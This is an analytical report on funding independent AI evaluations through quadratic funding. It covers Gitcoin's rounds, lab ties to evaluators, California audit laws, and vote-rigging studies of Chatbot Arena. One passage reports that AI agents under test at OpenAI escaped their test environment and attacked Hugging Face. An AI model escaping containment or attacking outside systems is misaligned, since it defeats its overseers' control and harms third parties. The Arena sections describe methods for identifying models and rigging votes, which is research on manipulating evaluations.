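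Gitcoin's other evidence is less formal. Using data from round 19, Miller and Khan found that CO-QF moved about $180,000 in matching funds between projects, compared with plain QF and the existing identity check. To judge whether the money had moved in the right direction, a colleague gave each project a "legitimacy score" from 1 to 5, which Miller and Khan call a "hand-wavey approximation". Money went from low-scoring projects to high-scoring ones. One person's impressions are weak evidence, especially if that person knew what the method was meant to do. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) claims that allocations improved by about 50% over plain QF but doesn't say how it measured this.

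The same article gives a more persuasive example, a project called Crypto Babes Club. It received donations from 207 wallets, all created at around the same time, which gave similar amounts and supported nothing else. Under the published algorithm, these donations would draw no match. Gitcoin added that even if the donors were real, they would be badly out of step with the wider community. That reasoning would also exclude a group of real newcomers, such as the people the Romanian project WarmOFF said it had brought in, if they supported only one project.

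### Projects with many donors and a small match

Round 20 led to several complaints of this sort. WalletX had the most donors in its category (689) and raised the most from them (about $1,340), but came second in matching funds. BerryLab had about 650 donations totalling $1,600, but received less matching money than a project with about 90 donations totalling $200. A forum participant compared the 50 largest donors to each of these two projects. BerryLab's top donors had together supported 34 of the category's 153 projects, while the smaller project's top donors had supported 152.

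Khan replied to another critic that donor counts were misleading, because fake accounts and airdrop farmers inflated them. He had some grounds for this, since Gitcoin had excluded 42% of the wallets in the round from matching after its identity model rated them very likely to be fake. But that doesn't show that BerryLab's donors were fake or colluding. More than 80% of the donors to another project that was disappointed with its match had passed the check, and Gitcoin thought the match was probably low because its donors' choices varied so little.

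A smaller round later that year allows a direct comparison. It had $25,000 in matching funds, 17 projects and 333 donors. The organisers' *[GG22 Retrospective]* lists what projects would have received under each formula:

| Project | Plain QF | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceDeck | $5,000 | $3,138 |
| Giveth | $4,110 | $2,078 |
| Allo Hacker Abode | $1,723 | $612 |
| Karma GAP | $993 | $2,060 |
| 1Hive Gardens | $946 | $2,061 |
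| Open Source Observer | $872 | $2,447 |

The organisers attributed the losses of VoiceDeck and Giveth to wallets that had donated to just one project. They said this made the results fairer but offered no evidence that the wallets were fake. One organiser suggested that plain QF might be better for a round meant to attract many new donors.

CO-QF also tends to even out the results, which Gitcoin called an unintended side effect in round 20. When Giveth recalculated its own earlier rounds with CO-QF, the top projects got less money, and fewer projects got almost nothing. The organisers of a climate round chose a half-and-half blend of CO-QF and plain QF. According to Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Round Retrospective*, they had found that CO-QF flattened the results and discouraged well-marketed projects, while plain QF became a popularity contest. A blend restores some of the reward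 for real popularity, but also some of the reward for fake accounts. In the $100 attack above, the accounts would again earn something even if they gave only to the owner's project.

### The late 2025 rounds run by Giveth

In October 2025 Giveth ran two rounds for Gitcoin, the developer tools round described earlier and another for software that helps blockchains work together. Giveth reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects, and that these donations determined how $300,000 in matching funds was divided, or about $8 for every dollar given. Donors had to reach a minimum Passport score, and only gifts above $1 counted.

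Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) says that its staff then searched the records by hand for fakes that had passed the check. Removing the suspects had "no practical influence" on the results after CO-QF, so Giveth left them in. CO-QF may already have discounted these accounts, there may have been very few of them, or they may have supported projects that had already reached the cap on matching funds. Giveth did not publish how many it found or what would have happened under plain QF, so readers can't tell which of these explains the result. The test also didn't cover any fakes that the staff missed.

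The identity check clearly accounted for much of the reduction in at least one project's matching funds. Recon, a software company, ranked fifth in donations and 13th in number of donors but 28th in matching funds. Giveth explained that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified for matching. Four of those nine came from people who had supported no other project, and CO-QF discounted them heavily.

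In the developer tools round, projects reached the $10,000 matching cap with very different numbers of donors. Giveth's figures for match per donor imply that Human Passport, whose scores decided which donors counted, reached it with about 604 donors, and a project called DeVouch with about 29. Giveth interprets a high match per donor as a sign of a diverse donor base, which may be true of DeVouch. But if 29 well-chosen donors can bring in $10,000, an attacker needs far fewer accounts than under plain QF, provided each one passes the identity check and has a convincingly varied record. There is no public estimate of what such an account costs.

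The interviewed managers' worry about participation is hard to test. Gitcoin's rounds had 35,109 donors in spring 2024, 28,190 that autumn, 9,991 in April 2025 and 1,286 in October 2025. The number of projects fell from 629 to 64 over the same period. Giveth attributes the fall in donors to the narrower choice of projects, the move to a new platform and donor fatigue. Some of the donors who left may also have been airdrop farmers and fake accounts that no longer found it worthwhile to donate.

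## Who pays for AI evaluations now, and has crowd funding been tried?

The rounds described so far paid mostly for blockchain software. Money for AI evaluations comes from labs, foundations, wealthy donors and governments, and specialists choose what to fund. No known quadratic round was set up specifically to pay for AI evaluations, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What labs give besides money

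An outside evaluator needs things that only a lab can supply, such as early access to a model and answers from the people who built it, and a bigger grant from someone else wouldn't provide them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

Labs also supply computing. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Labs charge for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text, so METR would otherwise have to pay for these. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided METR with access and tokens.

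In the autumn of 2026, two labs went further and began letting evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Mowshowitz also pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to offer any access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab, even if the lab pays nothing.

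### Who paid for the investigation of OpenAI?

The clearest recent example of mixed funding is an outside investigation of OpenAI. In July 2026, AI models it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. According to both Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July.

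The investigators used AI to read most of the records, which took about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which cites a report in TIME. The article concludes that the same company made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. OpenAI did fund the computing, but donors support the organisations that did the work. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). METR also relies mainly on donations.

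A customer would pay $400,000 for the credits, though they probably cost OpenAI less to provide. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators would have had to pay the customer's price. That is more than the whole $300,000 matching pool of Giveth's October 2025 rounds, so a crowd-funded pool of that size would not have covered the computing for even this one investigation.

### Grant programmes with lab money in them

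Labs also pay into shared funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together they put in over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. The funded projects include automated red teaming for biological risks and tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

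A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, first managed the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. The same four companies founded the forum, so the labs' own association now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their products. The fund chose the 11 projects from over 100 proposals through what the forum calls a rigorous review. There is no sign that a lab blocked an unwelcome proposal, but that was easier to rule out when an outside organisation managed the fund.

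Government programmes also accept lab money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI follow human intentions. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has grown from over £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The grants pay for alignment research, not for the institute's own tests of models, but the institute now has a funding relationship with companies whose models it tests.

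Some philanthropic funders support evaluation directly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports three such grants:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people
- $200,000 to Apart Research, for similar tests
- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, for a public dashboard that makes results from different tests comparable.

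The first two grants support work for the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on the most advanced models. Founders Pledge argues that the office has the authority to test these models but lacks the capacity, so private donors are paying for part of the regulator's work. METR has a small contract with the same office, and the UK institute also supports METR.

| Programme | Size | Money from labs | Who chooses the projects |
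|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since late 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, amounts not given | Reviewers, under the labs' association since 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million since July 2025 | £5.6 million from OpenAI, other labs' amounts not given | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Founders Pledge's evaluation grants | $763,000 in the first half of 2026 | None reported | Founders Pledge's staff |

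Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for assessments unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that labs pool money in a common fund, with their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, providing the first instalment. This would be steadier than donations and would stop any single lab from being an evaluator's only customer. But it would rely on the association to start the fund, unlike the compulsory fees that Kalkar and colleagues prefer.

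### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Philanthropic money can be tied to the labs as well. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. That projection covers giving to all causes, and only a small part would go to evaluations. But Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth.

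Because of this dependence, evaluators' budgets might shrink if AI companies lost much of their value, perhaps just when people most wanted to know what had gone wrong. A donor with a large stake in a lab could also lose money from a damaging test result. Few donors seem likely to try to suppress a result for that reason, since a single evaluation would rarely move a company's value by much. A more realistic worry is that they would prefer to fund evaluators who share their general view of the industry, without asking for a particular result.

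### Are the evaluators independent?

A public argument about these ties began in late 2026. It concerns the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. On 18 September the forum published an open letter asking all the leading labs to embed outside evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and over 200 later.

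Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. Labs should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings. The condition about other business is easy for a nonprofit like METR to meet, but could be harder for a large consultancy such as Accenture.

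Two months later, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members are not independent enough. Bak-Coleman mapped their links to AI companies and to charities from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded AI safety. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds support METR.

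Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached their inspectors through a charity. The comparison is effective because the criticism doesn't require anyone to have acted dishonestly. The test in METR's own policy is whether a conflict would give a reasonable outsider who knew about it "materially less trust" in an assessment, and Bak-Coleman thinks this one would.

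The disagreement is partly about which ties count. The forum's specific conditions on ownership, business and pay cover an evaluator's direct dealings with a lab. METR is stricter about donations and refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. Neither rule stops a foundation from funding an evaluator with money an investor made from AI, although the letter's general demand to disclose conflicts might cover this. The pool of funders is also small. For example, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation support both METR and the AI Safety Fund.

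Bak-Coleman followed up after people involved with the forum pointed to AEF-1, its more detailed standard from December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes several gaps in it:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a lab's competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.
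- It can't prevent a lab from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.
- An evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

The forum could fix most of these by rewriting the standard. The exception is future access, which would still create pressure even if all the money came from donors with no stake in AI.

The evidence so far shows that evaluators have ties to labs, but not that these ties have changed a result. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify an evaluation that a tie distorted, and at least one evaluator with lab-backed funding has criticised a funder. FAR.AI received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Google helped to pay for. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused a direct request for the same thing. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built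 its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. This case is evidence that lab funding doesn't always stop evaluators from criticising labs, but it isn't conclusive, because tests that evaluators chose not to run leave no record.

### What California now requires

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws that help show what a legislature currently means by an independent evaluator. Both allow a company to pay the auditor that examines it.

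SB 813 creates an official status for evaluators, called an independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. An approved organisation may charge "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. It must also report each year on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence.

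Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but an early version of the bill gave them a strong reason to. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This makes a favourable report less valuable to a lab, which should also reduce the pressure on evaluators to provide one.

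AB 1405 is about who may carry out certain audits. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take on a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.
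- It may not audit its own work.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company while the audit is under way.
- Nobody may audit a subject for which they had material responsibility as an employee of that company in the previous 12 months.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead. Breaking the rules can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

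Before the bill passed, lawmakers weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets auditors start negotiating as soon as the audit is done. An auditor who hopes for a job has the same incentive to be lenient as one who already has an offer, so the rule leaves a gap similar to the one Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

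Under AB 1405, "reasonable compensation" for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest. Neither law defines a reasonable fee, requires auditors to publish what they charge, or limits how many years in a row a company can hire the same auditor. A company can still choose its auditor and decline to rehire a strict one, even though no single fee depends on a result. Neither law specifically mentions free computing credits. If $400,000 of credits counts as a financial interest, the agency or a court may have to decide whether it is large enough to impair an auditor's judgement. The same uncertainty applies to a donor who owns shares in a lab.

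The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a stricter definition proposed by Anthropic, which would require an evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer. This still leaves unclear whether a large annual fee would count as a financial interest.

Reactions to the laws were mostly favourable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer national requirements but called the laws a step in the right direction.

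AB 1405 would probably not cover most crowd-funded evaluations, because a public benchmark or red-teaming exercise usually tests what a model does, not whether a company's internal controls comply with California law. Organisers of a funding round would therefore have to write their own rules on independence.

### Has anyone tried crowd funding?

The nearest precedent for a quadratic round is EA Community Choice, in which the charitable funding platform Manifund used quadratic funding in 2024 to support projects that serve the effective altruism community. Many people in that community care about AI safety, but the round was meant to build the community, not to test AI systems, so it provides little evidence about whether donors can choose good evaluations.

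Manifund gave participants money to donate. This let people without spare cash take part, but it also made fake accounts more valuable, a problem that Gitcoin's rounds mostly avoided. If each account came with $100, someone who registered 100 times could send $10,000 of the sponsor's money to a project before the formula added any match. A round that paid nurses or teachers to help choose AI evaluations would need much stronger identity checks than one where donors used their own money.

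Other organisations have come close to crowd-funding AI evaluations. Gitcoin has long experience with quadratic funding, but its October 2025 rounds funded software tools, not tests of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, is best known for asking people what they want from AI, without giving them money to allocate.

Ordinary donations already pay for some evaluations. METR accepts them through its website, and members of the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of the $763,000 in evaluation grants described above. But Founders Pledge's staff chose those projects, and its members are mostly entrepreneurs, so this is closer to a conventional charity fund than a public vote.

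METR's ban on donations from lab employees would be difficult to apply in a quadratic round. An employee who gave METR $10 would also direct some of the sponsor's matching money to it, perhaps far more than $10. METR could return the $10, but the match might also count as money given at an employee's direction. To follow its policy, METR would probably need the round operator to find out where donors work and exclude lab employees from the matching calculation. Gitcoin's identity checks test whether a donor is a real person and don't reveal the donor's employer.

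## Have crowd-run AI rankings already been gamed?

No crowd is known to have divided money between AI evaluations, but visitors to the website Chatbot Arena have cast millions of votes on which AI models give the best answers. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

There seems to be no public record of anyone moving the site's ranking with fake votes, although two simulations suggest that this would be easy if the site had no defences. Labs had an even easier way to influence the ranking, because the operator let them test many versions of a model in private and choose which one to release and have ranked.

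### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled A and B. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Voters therefore can't reward a model for its reputation, and they can't choose to judge a favourite because the site picks the two models.

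Arena then gives every model a score, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from one-on-one results. If A's score is d points higher than B's, then

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of the time, and if it leads by ten points, 51%. Because the method fits all the scores together, a vote can also change the scores of models that weren't in the battle. If A beats B, the score of any model that has often beaten A also goes up a little.

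### Rigging the vote in simulation

Two studies from January 2025 tested attacks on copies of about 1.7 million past votes, leaving the live site alone. To rig a blind vote, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that simple software could recognise most models with over 95% accuracy. In its simulations, the attacker votes only when the target model seems to be one of the pair:

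| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only in the target model's own battles wastes most prompts, because the target rarely comes up. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced this waste by using every battle, since any vote can affect the target's score. With 20,000 rigged votes, their method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only the target's battles.

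That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the models started at about 92nd place out of 129, where a few places matter little, and the simulated attacker knew which model was which. In a harder test, where software had to guess the names of 25 models, the average gain was five places with one version of the method and three with another. This test used only about 23,000 genuine votes, so each rigged vote counted for more than it would on the real site.

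### What would an attack cost?

The Google-led study estimated that an attack would cost $440 if Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for training the recognition software. Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, so a real attack would have cost more.

If each account could submit only 100 prompts, for example, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first. Verifying that many fake accounts by text message would add only about $540, at the average US price of $0.26 each. The study also considered discounting prompts that someone has already used. The attacker would then have to train software for each new prompt, which would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for all 206,000. But Min and colleagues' software also recognised models from their answers to prompts that weren't in its training data, so an attacker might avoid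 most of that cost.

Both studies also tried to spot rigged votes:

- Comparing each account's votes with those of ordinary users caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent. It missed those who copied the public ranking.
- Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking caught the copiers too, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone.
- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack.
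- Discarding votes against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning cut the gain from Min and colleagues' method from about ten places to six or seven.

The last of these would also discard honest votes. If one model should win 70% of its battles against another, honest voters will prefer the weaker model in the remaining 30%, and discarding those votes exaggerates the stronger model's lead.

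The researchers told Arena's operator about the weakness in August and September 2024. By January 2025, the operator was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It also told the Google-led team that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since the same study found that a careful attacker could avoid detection. Arena does not appear to have published counts of suspicious accounts like those Gitcoin produced for its rounds.

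### How secure is first place?

Very few votes may separate the top two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes or adding nine in the same dataset also changed the leader.

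The two models that swapped places in the first study were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the change would have mattered little. Finding the decisive votes also required searching the full data. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. When they required the new order to hold after allowing for the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

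An outsider can only add votes, and in separate Arena datasets on images and web development, Oyarhoseini and colleagues couldn't change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes. Their results are a good reason to ignore narrow leads, but they don't show that a real attacker could take first place with nine votes.

### Private testing by labs

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that labs could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and release the version they preferred. Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the main ranking shortly before it launched Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate image ranking. Google had ten between January and March 2025. They found no unreleased versions from academic labs.

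This gives a lab an advantage even if all its versions are identical, because luck affects every score. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the live site without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

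In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that can discard its lower scores benefits from noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That score would predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model, when the true rate is 50%.

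The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that it was about 50 points for 20 versions, though elsewhere they give 100 points for ten. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

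LMArena is right that new votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck. But they don't remove the advantage a lab gains by testing versions that really differ and choosing the one Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this testing a service because it helps labs find their best models. It benefits the public only if the voters' preferences match what other users need and the lab releases the version it tested.

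Meta's Llama 4 entry failed the second condition. In April 2025 the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator added the publicly available version to the site separately and promised to update its rules. Although it involved no fake voters, this is the clearest recorded case of a lab's score misrepresenting its product.

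### Unequal access to data

Labs also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company.

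Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions based on Arena prompts. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's ranking, but a correlation across many models may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question.

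They also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, while LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It denied favouring large labs, saying that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

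The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the rankings, and that they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than rivals' models. This is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, but in its reply LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 versions from Meta.

### What changed in 2026?

Arena has tightened its rules but still allows private testing. Under LMArena's earlier policy, a score carried a warning only if more than ten versions had been tested privately at once. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the warning to any model tested anonymously before release. The score stays "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes, though Arena doesn't say how many. A lab that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that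 it will release the same model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows labs to test several unreleased versions and withdraw any of them. Arena sends the labs their results privately and shares conversation data with them. As many as 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and set a firm limit on private versions, such as three at a time, but it has done neither.

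Arena has also changed how it collects votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May it has counted votes from battles inserted into ordinary conversations with a single model. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. In June it added a ranking of AI agents based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. Fake votes alone would affect such a ranking less, but the ranking depends more on the operator's choices. In October, Arena changed how it measures one type of error, and many models' scores on that measure shifted.

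Arena also now earns money from the labs it ranks. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations that September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*. By June 2026, the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

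Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026) and at $3.1 billion in October, in a funding round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). When it announced the October round, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on the role (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

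There is no evidence that any lab has bought a better rank, and Arena would have little to sell if people stopped trusting its ranking. But Arena decides how often models appear, when to retire them and how to calculate scores, and those decisions matter a great deal to some of its customers.

### How far does this apply to funding rounds?

In both Arena and quadratic funding, people with a stake in the result can take part, extra accounts are easy to create, and the operator can decide what counts. A funding round is more exposed in some ways, because donors have to know which project they are funding, while Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. A lab's employees or fans could therefore back a favoured evaluation without needing software to identify it.

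Arena also gets more protection from its size than QF rounds do. In the simulation, reaching first place took 3,127 rigged votes, more than twice the number of donors in Giveth's two October 2025 rounds. An Arena account can vote repeatedly, so an attacker needs extra accounts mainly to get around limits and avoid detection. Identity checks matter more under QF, where each additional account directly increases the match.

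Donating costs money, unlike voting on Arena. This should discourage people who would click a button for fun, but it is a weak barrier to anyone with a serious interest. Project owners get back what they give to their own projects. A lab that donated to get a particular test funded would not get its money back, but each dollar donated in Giveth's rounds directed about $8 of matching money.

Arena keeps recalculating its scores, so it can remove rigged votes months later, and honest votes gradually dilute any that remain. The dilution may be slow, since 100,000 votes from other users moved the attacker down only about one place in Min and colleagues' simulation. A funding round, by contrast, divides its pool once, so its operator has to find any fake donations before paying out.

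## How could a lab or another interested party capture the funding?

Most people who attacked Gitcoin's rounds wanted matching funds or free tokens, which would be of little use to a lab. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion. A $100,000 matching pool is less than a ten-millionth of that. But if a damaging test result reduced the company's value by one millionth, shareholders would lose $1.5 million. If a lab interfered, it would be to influence which tests take place. It would gain if the public paid for tests the lab expected to pass, and if tests that might embarrass it ran out of money.

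Because the pool is fixed, every dollar that a lab moves to a mild test comes from another project, so the lab can fund mild tests and take money from demanding ones at the same time. Capturing part of the pool may be enough. If a demanding test costs $50,000 to run, cutting its match to $40,000 may stop it, unless the evaluator can find the other $10,000 elsewhere.

There is no known quadratic funding round for AI evaluations, so there is no record of anyone capturing one. The evidence comes from software grants, election donations and a public consultation, so applying it to labs is an inference.

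### Who else would have a motive?

Of the parties likely to capture the funding, only evaluators would receive the match themselves, as Gitcoin's project owners do. In round 14, Gitcoin estimated that investigating suspicious projects had kept $80,000 in matching funds from being misallocated, more than 11 times what the investigations cost. The investigators also found projects that had qualified for rounds 8 to 11 but later broke the rules, some by changing their purpose. An evaluator could similarly propose a demanding test, collect the match and then deliver an easier test.

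A lab would want harsh tests of its competitors' models. If a competitor's model was known to give bad medical advice, the lab's staff could all donate to a test of medical advice. The result might be accurate and even useful, but if every lab did this, the lab with the most employees would have the most say over whose weaknesses the public heard about.

Shareholders in a lab have much the same interests as the lab, while anyone betting that its share price will fall would welcome a damaging result. Advocacy groups might favour tests likely to produce alarming or reassuring headlines, depending on their cause, and they already have mailing lists of people willing to act. One round manager interviewed by Miller and colleagues said that a project with lots of friends could "slightly farm the mechanism" by getting them to keep donating, which needn't involve any dishonesty. Gitcoin also had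 no settled way to tell whether a well-marketed project's supporters were doing any good for anyone else.

Evaluators seem most likely to cheat in a small round, because $50,000 matters to them. Labs would have more reason to get involved once regulators or journalists started to rely on the tests.

### Fake donors bought from a contractor

Fake accounts would be the cheapest way to capture the funding. Verifying 400 accounts by text message would cost $104 at the average US price of $0.26 each, plus whatever the accounts donated. The main defences, identity checks and searches of the donation records, would both make the attack more expensive. A lab also has much more to lose from exposure than an anonymous project owner does, so it seems unlikely to open the accounts itself. It might instead pay a marketing firm to find supporters and ask little about how the firm does it.

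In 2017 the US broadband industry funded a campaign that produced millions of fake public comments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing content or charging more for faster delivery. It received over 22 million. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to Arbel (2021, *New York Attorney General*), Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each.

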